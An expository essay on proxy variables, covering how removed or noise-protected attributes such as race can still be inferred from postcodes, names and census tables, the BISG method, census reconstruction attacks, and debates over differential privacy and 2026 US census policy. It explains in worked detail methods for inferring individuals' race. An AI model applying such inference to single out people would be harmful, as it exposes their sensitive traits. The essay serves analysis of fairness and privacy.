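# Proxy variables: inferring protected attributes after they are removed or privatised, and whether proxies count as personal data

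## What a proxy variable is and why it survives removal of the attribute

A proxy variable is a piece of data that correlates with something it does not record. Postcodes are the usual example. Suppose a bank trains a model on twenty years of its own records to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. The records contain nothing about race, but people in them from postcode F-67075 defaulted more often than others, so the model gives applicants from that postcode poor scores and the bank turns them down. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the refusals fall mainly on that group, even though nobody at the bank looked at anyone's ethnicity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses this example to explain why leaving race out of the data does not necessarily prevent discrimination.

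The protected attribute here is race. An attribute is protected if the law restricts basing decisions on it or using data about it; other examples are sex, religion and health. The list depends on the statute. For the US, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course book from Stanford's MS&E 125, lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, with variations between employment, credit and housing law. A proxy is a feature (one column of the data), or a set of features, from which someone can predict a protected attribute better than from its base rate alone, meaning the share of the population that has it. "Proxy" can also mean a stand-in for the outcome that a model predicts, as when police forces count arrests because they cannot count crimes. This second kind of proxy raises a separate measurement problem.

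Organisations commonly hide a protected attribute in one of two ways. They can remove it from the data that go into the model, a policy researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Or they can privatise it by masking it with random noise, so that the collected or published value reveals only a limited amount about the person.

Some proxies are single features. A first name on a CV usually reveals gender, and so does a degree from Wellesley College, a women's college. Others work only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the name on a CV with a browsing history, where a single page visit reveals little but the whole list reveals much more. The US retailer Target reportedly built a pregnancy score in this way from purchases of about 25 products. Combined proxies are harder to remove from a data set, because an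 employer can delete names but has no obvious column to delete when a pattern is spread over hundreds of them.

Computer scientists call this spread-out information a redundant encoding, because other data also record, in effect, membership of the protected group. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, described it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", and noted that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised it. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, brought the problem into US legal scholarship. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed ignoring protected attributes as ineffective for the same reason. That view has changed little since. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) applies it to hiring, where a CV without gender or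 ethnicity still shows where the applicant lives.

### How weak proxies add up

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If a group makes up 20% of the population, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Now take a feature that is three times as common inside the group as outside it. Statisticians call that number the likelihood ratio, and learning that a person has the feature multiplies the odds by it. One such feature brings the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%, so the best guess is still that the person is not a member. With three such features, independent of one another within each group, the odds become

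0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

and the probability is 6.75 / 7.75, or 87%.

A head count gives the same answer. Suppose 60% of members have each of the three features and 20% of non-members do. In a town of 10,000 people there are 2,000 members, of whom 432 have all three features, and 8,000 non-members, of whom 64 do. Of those 496 people, 87% are members. The other 1,568 members lack at least one feature, so the evidence about them is weaker or suggests they are not members. Proxies of this kind can therefore identify some members of a group with high confidence while leaving the membership of most others uncertain.

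A protected attribute becomes easier to infer as the number of features grows. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the US when they wrote it. One such site is nearly useless for guessing someone's gender, but a browsing history contains many. They conclude that the protected attribute is generally redundant in large data sets, and that a model trained without it will compute essentially the same function from the other columns.

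That conclusion assumes the features are independent, but real features overlap. If the three features in the example always occur together (say postcode, nearest school and usual supermarket, which all mostly reflect the neighbourhood), the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 43%. Partial overlap usually gives a probability between 43% and the figure for independent features.

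In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) used the health records of about 5.2 million US patients to test how much other data improves predictions of race from name and address. They first trained a model on names and addresses, then added more than 1,000 features, including insurance plans, allergies, diagnoses and procedures. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC across racial groups rose only from 0.893 to 0.907, and the share of Black patients whom the model correctly identified rose from 40% to 44%. Without names and addresses, the other features together never predicted race as well as names and addresses alone.

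This is good evidence against the idea that more data must eventually reveal everything, but much weaker evidence for removal as a policy. Before the medical data were added, a few informative columns were enough for the model to do much better than guessing. How informative the columns are also varies widely between data sets. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns in several standard research data sets. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a data set on incomes, and 0.68 for race in Folktables, which comes from the US census.

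### What noise does and does not hide

Privatising an attribute runs into the same arithmetic. The standard guarantee is differential privacy. A randomised procedure M satisfies it, with parameter ε (epsilon), if for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 for ε = 1, so a small ε means strong privacy. The simplest procedure that meets this guarantee is randomised response, in which a person reports the truth with a fixed probability and the opposite otherwise.

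The factor caps the likelihood ratio. With ε = 1.1 it is about 3, so an observer who starts at odds of 0.25 can reach odds of at most 0.75 from the privatised answer, even if they know everyone else's record. The answer can therefore reveal as much as one of the weak features above. But the guarantee applies only to the output of the noisy procedure. If the three ordinary features appear unaltered alongside the privatised answer, they still bring the probability to 87% by themselves. Differential privacy also does not aim to hide the correlation between postcode and ethnicity, which is a fact about the population and comes out nearly the same whether or not any one person takes part.

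Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* that differential privacy limits what an adversary can learn because one individual contributed data, but does not restrict which facts about that individual a company then uses. They also think it is impossible to guarantee that a company with detailed background knowledge cannot infer something like a pregnancy, so they propose restricting the use of such inferences instead.

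### How a proxy carries old bias into new decisions

Any harm described so far comes from someone learning a fact, but a proxy can also disadvantage a group without anyone learning who belongs to it.

Take an employer with two groups of applicants, A and B, equally large and equally skilled. In the past its managers hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The employer now trains a model on those decisions, deletes the group and keeps only the postcode. There are two postcodes, and 90% of each group live in "their" one. The model's score for a postcode is the past hiring rate there:

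- A's postcode: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57
- B's postcode: 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33

People in group A mostly get the higher score and people in group B mostly the lower one:

- average score in group A: 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.546
- average score in group B: 0.1 × 0.57 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.354

Removing the attribute reduces the gap from 0.30 to 0.192, so 64% of it survives. Postcode matches group for 90% of people and doesn't for 10%, a difference of 0.8. The gap is multiplied by 0.8 once when the model learns from postcodes and again when the employer applies the model to them, which leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original gap. If postcode matched group for only 70% of people, 16% of the gap would survive. At 99%, nearly all of it would.

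An employer has to turn these average scores into decisions. Suppose it hires everyone who scores above 0.5. It then hires everyone from A's postcode and nobody from B's, which means 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap is now 80 percentage points, much larger than the one the managers left. If the employer had kept the group in the data, the scores would have been 0.60 and 0.30, and the same cut-off would have admitted all of group A and none of group B. Deleting the attribute therefore reduced the gap, but only from 100 points to 80.

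Real data behave in much the same way. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some members of the disadvantaged group who had a favourable outcome as having an unfavourable one, then trained models on the altered data without the protected attribute. They tested the models on clean data and compared how often the models correctly identified people in each group who had the favourable outcome. In Adult, where the other columns nearly determine gender, relabelling 20% of the women with high incomes widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55. In Folktables, where the proxies for race are weaker, the gap rose from 5 points to at most 9, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

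The two data sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone proves little. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute from each data set, one at a time. The false labels did less damage as the proxies got weaker.

Removing the protected attribute still helps more than the literature tends to acknowledge. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained pairs of models, one with the protected attribute and one without, on two US census data sets and one on Swiss job-seekers. They measured statistical disparity, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. Leaving the attribute out reduced this disparity by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% and sometimes rose. The largest reductions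 were for sex; for race in the census data, the reduction was around 20%.

A small model of incomes in New York shows why removing a protected attribute can change many predictions while barely affecting accuracy. Given education and sex, the model predicted an income of at least $50,000 for men with an associate's degree (a two-year college degree), but for women only if they had a master's degree or higher. Given education alone, it used the same threshold for both, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%. The model is a logistic regression, which, when given sex, subtracts a fixed penalty for being a woman. Even a modest penalty reverses many predictions close to the cut-off, where the two outcomes are almost equally likely. Removing the attribute therefore removes the part of the gap that comes from using it directly, but not the part that comes from the other columns.

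### Features that predict the outcome in their own right

In the hiring example, the postcode had no connection with skill and predicted past decisions only because the managers had favoured one group. A feature can also produce a gap when no decision in the training data was biased. Income helps predict whether someone will repay a loan, for reasons any lender could defend, but average income differs between ethnic groups, so a lender that uses it will refuse some groups more often. Barocas and Selbst argue that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership, and that withholding them makes the decisions less accurate for everybody. Höltgen and Oliver found gains with little loss of accuracy, but these came from dropping the attribute itself, so they do not show that dropping income would also have little effect on accuracy.

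Many features do both, so there is no agreement on which ones count as proxies. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts the answers into three groups and tests them on two invented cases. In one, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the other, a lender's model uses postcodes and disproportionately rejects Black and Latino borrowers.

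On the statistical account of Prince and Schwarcz (2020), a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. This definition includes the Facebook group but not the postcode, which also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment among people of the same race. On a historical account, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains the correlation, which includes the postcode but probably not the Facebook group. Under US constitutional law, a feature is a proxy if somebody chose it in order to select by the protected attribute. The leading case, from 1979, concerned a preference for veterans in Massachusetts state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men.

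Hellman thinks no definition can settle which features count as proxies without a view on why discrimination is wrong, because calling a feature a proxy means saying that people should treat it like the attribute itself. In the purely statistical sense, a proxy is anything that predicts the attribute better than its base rate, which implies nothing about how people should treat it. Banning every such feature would leave most models with few inputs, so researchers have devised formal tests to identify the objectionable ones.

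Hellman notes that under a narrower ban, such as one on postcodes, training would find another feature that correlates with race, perhaps slightly less well, and then another if that one were banned too. *Classification* gives the extreme example of an imaginary start-up that predicts income from DNA. The genome contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the US, so the model would probably beat random guessing, and deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

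### The legal terms

Discrimination law mainly prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without justification. The rough US counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the line between them is sharper in the US than elsewhere.

How the law classifies a proxy affects how hard it is to justify. A lender that uses race openly faces a very heavy burden of justification, but the burden is much lighter if it uses postcode and this counts only as a neutral rule. In US employment law, as Barocas and Selbst explain, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact as a business necessity when it predicts how well people will do the job, and data mining is meant to find such predictors. They conclude that a model would often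 be lawful even where the correlations behind it reflect past prejudice.

Privacy law regulates how data are handled, regardless of any decision later based on them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A postcode in a named applicant's loan file is therefore personal data, as is a list of that person's purchases. A company may process such data if it has a lawful basis and follows the regulation's other rules.

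Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special category data, which include data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. It forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The list only partly overlaps with discrimination law, which also protects sex and age. For some categories, including ethnic origin, Article 9 covers data "revealing" the characteristic. A postcode can reveal ethnic origin to some degree, and EU courts have had to decide how indirectly data may reveal a characteristic and still be covered.

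Inference, harm and legal protection can occur separately. The employer's model puts group B at a disadvantage without estimating who is in it, while a shop may infer that a customer is pregnant and only send them a coupon. Each case therefore raises three separate questions. The first is whether someone can infer the protected attribute from the remaining data, such as a surname, a noisy census table, an X-ray image or a piece of writing. The second is whether the inference, or the correlation behind it, harms people once a lender, an advertiser or a government agency acts on it. The third is whether the law protects the proxy as it protects the attribute.

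## Race predicted from names and addresses with privatised US census data

In each census, the US Census Bureau asks every household for the age, sex and race of its members, and publishes the answers as tables for areas as small as a city block. For the 2020 census, the Bureau privatised these tables by adding random noise, largely to stop anyone from working out a particular person's race. Researchers soon found that anyone with a list of names and addresses could predict race from the noisy tables about as well as from the older ones, but they disagreed about whether this was a failure of privacy.

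### Why the Bureau added noise

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a respondent. Leaving out names is not enough, because if the tables for a block show only one man aged 43 and list him as Asian, a neighbour who knows his age can learn his race. To guard against this, in 1990, 2000 and 2010 the Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. It matched the households on their numbers of adults and children, so each block's population stayed exact, but its racial make-up could be slightly wrong.

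*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes how Bureau staff then attacked their own 2010 tables. For each block, staff used software to find a list of individual records (age, sex, race and ethnicity) that fitted all the published tables at once. These records had no names, so staff matched them by age, sex and address to an outside list of named people and took each person's race from the matching record.

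When the outside list came from commercial databases, the attack identified more than 52 million people, about 17% of the population, according to Georgetown CCF's *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). As a worst case, staff also used the Bureau's own confidential records as the outside list and found a match for 85% of people. Of those matches, 75% gave the right race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 97% of matches were right, but they covered only 1.5% of people. A Bureau policy committee found these rates unacceptable for 2020.

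The replacement, the TopDown algorithm, is differentially private. It adds random noise to the counts in each table, then adjusts them so that none is negative and the figures for small areas add up to those for large ones. State population totals, which determine seats in Congress, stay exact. The Bureau tested the algorithm on the 2010 census with ε at 4.5 and 12.2 before choosing 19.61. At that setting the factor e^ε is about 328 million, so the formal privacy guarantee is very weak. The noise still changes small counts. Francis compared the noisy and swapped tables for 2010 and found that the count of a block's largest racial group typically differed by about three people in the smallest blocks and four in the largest.

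### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, estimates a person's race from a surname and an address. Expert witnesses use it in voting rights cases, because most states do not record the race of voters, and companies such as Meta have used it to check their systems for racial bias. The formula is

Pr(race | surname, block) ∝ Pr(race | surname) × Pr(block | race).

The first factor, taken from a national list of surnames, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second, taken from the census tables, is the share of that race's whole population that lives in the block. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the user multiplies the two numbers for each race, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

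Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a block is home to 5 in every 100,000 Black people and 1 in every 100,000 white people. The products are

- Black: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0
- white: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

and the probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 2.0 / 2.6, or 77%. In terms of odds, the surname gives 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67, and the address multiplies this by a likelihood ratio of 5.

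Some versions of BISG start from the racial make-up of the block and multiply by how common the surname is within each race, which is algebraically the same as starting from the surname. Both versions assume that, among people of one race, surname and block are independent. That fails if, say, people with Vietnamese surnames and people with Chinese surnames live in different neighbourhoods, because the census tables that BISG uses count both as Asian. First and middle names can be added as further factors, with the same kind of assumption.

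Noise tends to affect predictions more in small blocks. Suppose the wider population consists of 1 million Black and 4 million white people, so the block in the example has 50 Black and 40 white residents. If noise changes these counts to 46 and 44, the estimate falls from 77% to 74%, and the best guess is still "Black". In a block with 5 Black and 4 white residents, the estimate also starts at 77%, but if noise changes the counts to 2 and 7, the estimate falls to 43% and the best guess becomes "white". Few people live in blocks this small, and noise moves some estimates closer to the truth, so noise can change many individual predictions without much effect on overall accuracy.

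### Accuracy with the noisy tables

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, measured the effect on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The state asks voters for their race and publishes the answers, so the researchers could check each prediction against what the person had reported. About 70% of the voters were white, 22.5% Black, 3.4% Hispanic and 1.5% Asian. The researchers ran BISG with the swapped 2010 tables, then with each noisy version of them, and kept everything else the same. They assigned each voter to the most probable race and counted the errors:

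| Names used | Swapped tables | Noisy, ε = 4.5 | Noisy, ε = 12.2 | Noisy, ε = 19.61 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 15.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| Surname and first name | 12.1% | 12.5% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| Surname, first and middle name | 10.0% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The final noise raised the error rate by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Knowing a person's middle name improved predictions about ten times as much as removing the noise would have. With ε = 12.2, the predictions were, if anything, slightly better than with the swapped tables. Kenny and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the noise might by chance have resembled real population changes between 2010 and 2021. The final version has a larger ε but gave slightly worse predictions, perhaps because the Bureau had also changed the adjustment step, which reduced errors for larger areas and probably increased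 them for single blocks.

The low overall error rates partly reflect the number of white voters, who are the easiest to classify. With the final tables and all three names, BISG misclassified 4% of white voters, 21% of Black voters, 24% of Hispanic and Asian voters, and 64% of those in the "other" category. The test may also overstate BISG's accuracy, because the tables of first and middle names came from the voter files of six southern states, including North Carolina, and so partly described the same people. This overlap affects every column of the table equally, so the comparison between noisy and swapped data still holds.

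Individual predictions changed more than the totals. Kenny and colleagues re-examined a voting rights case about the school board of East Ramapo, New York. Black and Hispanic people made up 35% of eligible voters, but district-wide elections often produced an all-white board. After the case, the district switched to electing members by ward. The researchers used BISG to predict the race of 58,253 voters and simulated 10,000 ward maps. According to the swapped tables, 6,462 of the maps had two wards in which most voters were Black or Hispanic. According to the final noisy tables, 20% of those 6,462 maps had two such wards and 66% had none.

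New York does not record voters' race, so this comparison cannot show which tables were closer to the truth. Kenny and colleagues also warn against generalising from one district. But the comparison does show that noise can interfere with a legitimate use of BISG in a small area even where it hardly affects someone predicting race across a state.

### Guessing the majority race

Predicting race from the noisy tables does not require a name. Francis looked up the largest racial and ethnic group in each block and guessed that every adult there belonged to it. He measured precision, the share of guesses that were right, and recall, the share of people he made a guess about. He left out blocks where the largest group had fewer than five people, which excluded 2% of the population.

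For the remaining 98%, the average precision was 75%. For 23% of people it was at least 95%, and for 11% it was practically 100%, because everyone in their block had the same race and ethnicity. The Bureau's simulated attack had also reached 75% precision, but with a recall of 85%, and it needed each person's age and sex as well as their address. The noise made almost no difference to Francis's guesses. It can change which group appears largest only where two groups are nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one then barely lowers precision. In a block split 51 to 49, for example, precision falls from 51% to 49%.

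Francis calls his method a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block tables so that people can learn who lives where, and he does not conclude that the noisy tables fail to protect privacy. In an example from a Bureau handbook, Alice guesses that Bob reported his race as white because she knows he lived in Montana, where 89.4% of people did. The Bureau accepts this kind of inference, so Francis argues that it cannot treat its own attack's 75% success rate as alarming, and that the attack was not good evidence that swapping had failed. He also cites a simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper, who filled imaginary blocks at random from national statistics. Their random records matched on all five characteristics 41% of the time, compared with 45% for the Bureau's reconstruction.

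One weakness of the comparison is that guessing the majority race is always wrong for people who differ from the majority of their block. In a block with 99 white residents and one Asian resident, a man aged 43, the majority guess has a precision of 99% but misses him. The reconstruction attack can find him, because the exact tables contain one record with his age and sex, and that record gives his race. Two methods with the same average precision can therefore expose different people, and those whom only the reconstruction attack can expose have the most reason to want protection. Francis comes close to this point when he asks the Bureau for cases in which its attack revealed substantially more than the tables are meant to reveal. His own experiment could not supply such cases, because its ground truth was the swapped data, which already hides some of these people.

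### Absolute and counterfactual risk

Kenny and colleagues first circulated their results in 2021 and presented the accuracy of BISG as a reason to doubt the new system. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) replied within days. Its ten signatories, including several of the computer scientists who developed differential privacy, compared BISG to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows about this discovery and learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer. The studies behind that conclusion took place before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. The signatories argued that BISG likewise applies a general pattern linking names, places and ethnicity to anyone with a given name and location. If a woman moves to another neighbourhood, the prediction of her ethnicity changes even though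 her ethnicity is the same. On this view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the noisy tables worked as intended, since they preserved the pattern and hid the individual answers.

The two groups used different measures of risk. Absolute disclosure risk is the probability that an observer can correctly infer something about a person once the data are public. Counterfactual disclosure risk, the only one of the two that differential privacy limits, is the part of that probability that depends on the person's own record. It compares what the observer infers from the published data with what they would have inferred if that record had been missing or different.

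Absolute and counterfactual risk can differ greatly. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people on a block are Black, and the Bureau publishes the count with ε = 0.1, a strict setting that typically adds or subtracts 10 or 20 people. An observer knows that Bob lives there and puts the chance that he is Black at 20%. The observer raises this to about 95% after seeing a published count close to 950. If Bob had never filled in the form, the true count would have been 949 and the observer would have reached the same conclusion. Bob's absolute risk has risen almost fivefold, but his counterfactual risk is close to zero.

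In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) accepted that BISG does not violate differential privacy and that some wording in their first version had been too strong. They maintained that absolute risk also matters, because the Bureau had adopted the new system mainly to protect people's race and its published tables still made race much easier to infer. They quoted a report that the Bureau had commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. According to JASON, everybody is supposed to be in the census, so nobody learns anything from the fact that a particular person is in it. JASON said the Bureau should be concerned about whether its data let someone infer a person's characteristics more accurately and confidently than they could without the data.

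Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of North Carolina voters from names alone, then added the final noisy census tables. Adding the tables cut the error rate from 40.9% to 15.5% with surnames only, from 27.5% to 12.4% with first names and surnames, and from 19.0% to 10.2% with first, middle and last names. On average, the tables changed the estimated probability of a voter's true race by a factor of about 2 for white voters, 14 for Asian voters and more than 21 for the "other" group.

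The first of these comparisons exaggerates what the block tables contribute. About 70% of the voters were white, so guessing "white" every time would have been wrong for only 30% of them. The 40.9% error rate comes from applying national surname statistics to one state without adjusting for who lives there. The comparison with all three names is more convincing, since the 19.0% error rate is well below 30% and the noisy tables still remove almost half of the remaining errors.

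Kenny and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they describe this before-and-after change as exactly what differential privacy controls. In the example of Bob's block, ε = 0.1 would cap the change at a factor of about 1.1, but the observer's estimate rose almost fivefold. The cap holds for an observer who already knows everyone else's answers, or who believes that other people's answers are no guide to Bob's, whereas BISG assumes that they are a guide.

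The smoking analogy has limits. A link between smoking and cancer is a fact about human beings, and others can use it without any particular group of patients having to reveal anything. The racial make-up of a block is a fact about its residents, who may number only a dozen. If they all gave the same answer, the "population pattern" consists of their answers, and publishing it discloses each resident's race with near certainty. Bun and colleagues can reply that adding or removing one record would not change the pattern. That is true of each resident separately, but it gives the residents as a group little protection.

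Still, they identify a real difficulty with absolute risk as a standard. Any accurate table of race by neighbourhood raises that risk, so the Bureau could not publish such tables if it had to keep absolute risk low. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge how hard this risk is to control and do not propose a limit on it. Their error rates also do not test the protection that noise is best suited to provide. Noise protects the only Asian man in a white block by making it unclear whether the tables describe him or nobody, but there are too few people like him to affect an average over 5.8 million voters.

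Both sides are therefore right about the quantities they measure. Noise makes it harder to learn a person's answer when it differs from their neighbours' answers, but does little to hide an answer that the neighbours share.

### Measuring an attack against a baseline

Francis and the JASON report both imply that an attack's success rate means little until someone subtracts what an observer could have inferred anyway. A precision of 75% sounds alarming, but it is no improvement if a simple guess is right 75% of the time. One way to express the gain is the share of the baseline's errors that the attack removes:

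(attack precision − baseline precision) / (1 − baseline precision).

If the baseline is right 75% of the time and the attack 90%, the attack removes 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, of the errors.

The difficulty is choosing a baseline, because the participants in this dispute use three different ones. JASON and Kenny and colleagues compare the published data with no census data at all. By that measure, the final tables removed 46% of the errors that remained when all three names were known. Francis compares an attack with the inferences that the Bureau means to allow, such as guessing the majority race. By that measure, the Bureau's own attack shows no gain on average. Bun and colleagues compare the published data with the same data minus one person's record. By that measure, BISG shows practically no gain except in the smallest blocks.

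The first baseline counts neighbourhood statistics as part of the harm, while the second and third treat them as information anyone may use. The choice depends on what the Bureau has promised its respondents. If it has promised that answering truthfully will not expose them, the third baseline fits best. If it has promised that the census will not help strangers infer their race, only the first fits, and publishing block tables by race breaks that promise with or without noise.

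### The 2026 ban on noise

The US government has since abandoned noise, for reasons unrelated to BISG. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use "noise infusion" in any statistical product. They must instead prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The stated priority is accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) refers to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and explains that the ban also covers most synthetic data and swapping, the older method. The Census Bureau may still round figures up or down at random, according to Jarosz, Lee and Dick's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic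 and Economic Data?* (2026).

With noise, an agency can publish a slightly wrong number for a small place, but coarsening often means publishing no separate number for that place. Damien Desfontaines, who had signed the statement with Bun and Dwork, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that banning a tool does not remove the trade-off between detail and confidentiality. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) reports in its briefing *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern about the order.

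The order began to affect data releases within two months. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said that it had not set a release date for the latest one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, because it was still assessing the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to complain of an indefinite delay. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported, from attendees' notes, that officials had told a statistics conference that the Bureau would stop publishing entire data sets. One official said that small populations had always been the hardest to protect.

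The 2030 tables for drawing electoral districts will probably lose detail as well. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials warned that the last such file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less information on race, no count of people of voting age, and figures for blocks only in some areas. The Bureau plans to publish trial tables in mid-2027.

Less detailed data would weaken BISG in a way that noise did not. In the example above, the address multiplied the odds by 5 because Black people made up a much larger share of the block than of the whole population. If the Bureau published race only for a larger and more mixed area, the factor might be 2, and the estimate would fall from 77% to 57%. A rule intended to make statistics more accurate could therefore do more to prevent the inference of race than the privacy system it replaced. It would also make it harder to detect discrimination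 with BISG.

A second proposal, a draft rule that the Trump administration published on 9 September, would go further and remove the questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, as NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked planning documents give the ban on noise as a reason for dropping the questions. The draft would remove the source of new block tables by race, but the June order does not affect tables already published, so the 2020 ones remain available. They may stay useful for some time, since the tables that Kenny and colleagues used to predict the race of voters in 2021, with an error rate of 10% to 15%, described the population of 2010.

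## Random noise on a protected attribute and its effect on decisions

The Census Bureau collected people's true answers and added noise only to the tables it published, which required people to trust the bureau. When people may not trust the collector, their phone or browser can add the noise before it sends the answer. This is called local differential privacy. Google has used it to gather statistics from Chrome, and Apple has used it to learn which emoji people type. Researchers have also proposed using it for race and sex, so that a lender can train a less biased model without learning any one person's true answer. But the lender may still be able to infer that answer from the person's other data, and a model trained on noisy answers may favour a different group from one trained on true answers.

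### Randomised response

A procedure M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two true answers v and v′ and any possible output y,

Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(v′) = y].

The standard definition compares two data sets, while this one compares two answers that the same person might give. For a yes/no question, randomised response meets the condition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys in which people might give evasive answers. The device reports the truth with probability

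e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite otherwise. The truth probability is 50% at ε = 0, 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3.

The collector cannot tell whether any one "yes" is true, but can still estimate totals. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people belong to a group and ε = 1. About 1,462 members and 2,152 non-members will report "yes", or 36.1% of everyone. The collector knows that 26.9% would report "yes" if nobody belonged to the group and 73.1% if everyone did. Since 36.1% is one fifth of the way from 26.9% to 73.1%, the collector can estimate that the group makes up 20% of the population.

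As before, the guarantee covers only the noisy answer and not any unaltered proxies. At ε = 1, the answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Suppose that a stranger is as likely as not to belong to the group, and that the collector also has a proxy with a likelihood ratio of 9. If both point towards membership, the probabilities are

- noisy answer alone: odds of 2.7, or 73%
- proxy alone: odds of 9, or 90%
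- both together: odds of 2.7 × 9 = 24.5, or 96%

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) state this limit explicitly in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. They imagine a company whose customer data exclude race and a regulator that holds the missing column. The two train a lending model together so that its error rates are similar for every racial group, and they add noise during training to protect race. If postcode matches race perfectly, the company can still infer each customer's race, and the training may reveal the match. The noise prevents only leaks that go beyond such population-level patterns. Inference from these patterns is what the census researchers disagreed about.

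That protection still has practical value. A support vector machine, a common type of model, contains some of its training records. If race is one of the columns and the training adds no noise, anyone who obtains the model can read the race of the customers in those records, even when race correlates with nothing else in the data.

### Training a model on noisy group labels

Experiments on whether such noise makes decisions fairer had given conflicting results, so Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, worked out the effect mathematically. They start from records of past decisions, each with a person's group, other features and the outcome. They train one model on the true records and another on otherwise identical records whose group column has been altered by randomised response, using the same training method for both.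 They then give both models the true data of new people and compare the statistical disparity of their decisions.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi test on true data because, they argue, a model in use will probably receive true values, and proxies may reveal a person's group anyway. The noise therefore protects the people whose records trained the model, but not the applicants whose cases the model decides.

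Their proofs rest on two assumptions. The first is that, for each combination of group and feature values, the model gives a favourable decision if at least half of the matching training records had one. The second, which they call uniform discrimination, is that if group B has a lower rate of favourable outcomes than group A among people with one set of features, it does not have a higher rate among people with any other set.

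Under the majority rule, the decision depends on a surplus, the number of favourable training records minus the number of unfavourable ones. If p is the probability that randomised response reports the truth, the noise mixes the two groups' surpluses:

noisy surplus of B = p × (surplus of B) + (1 − p) × (surplus of A).

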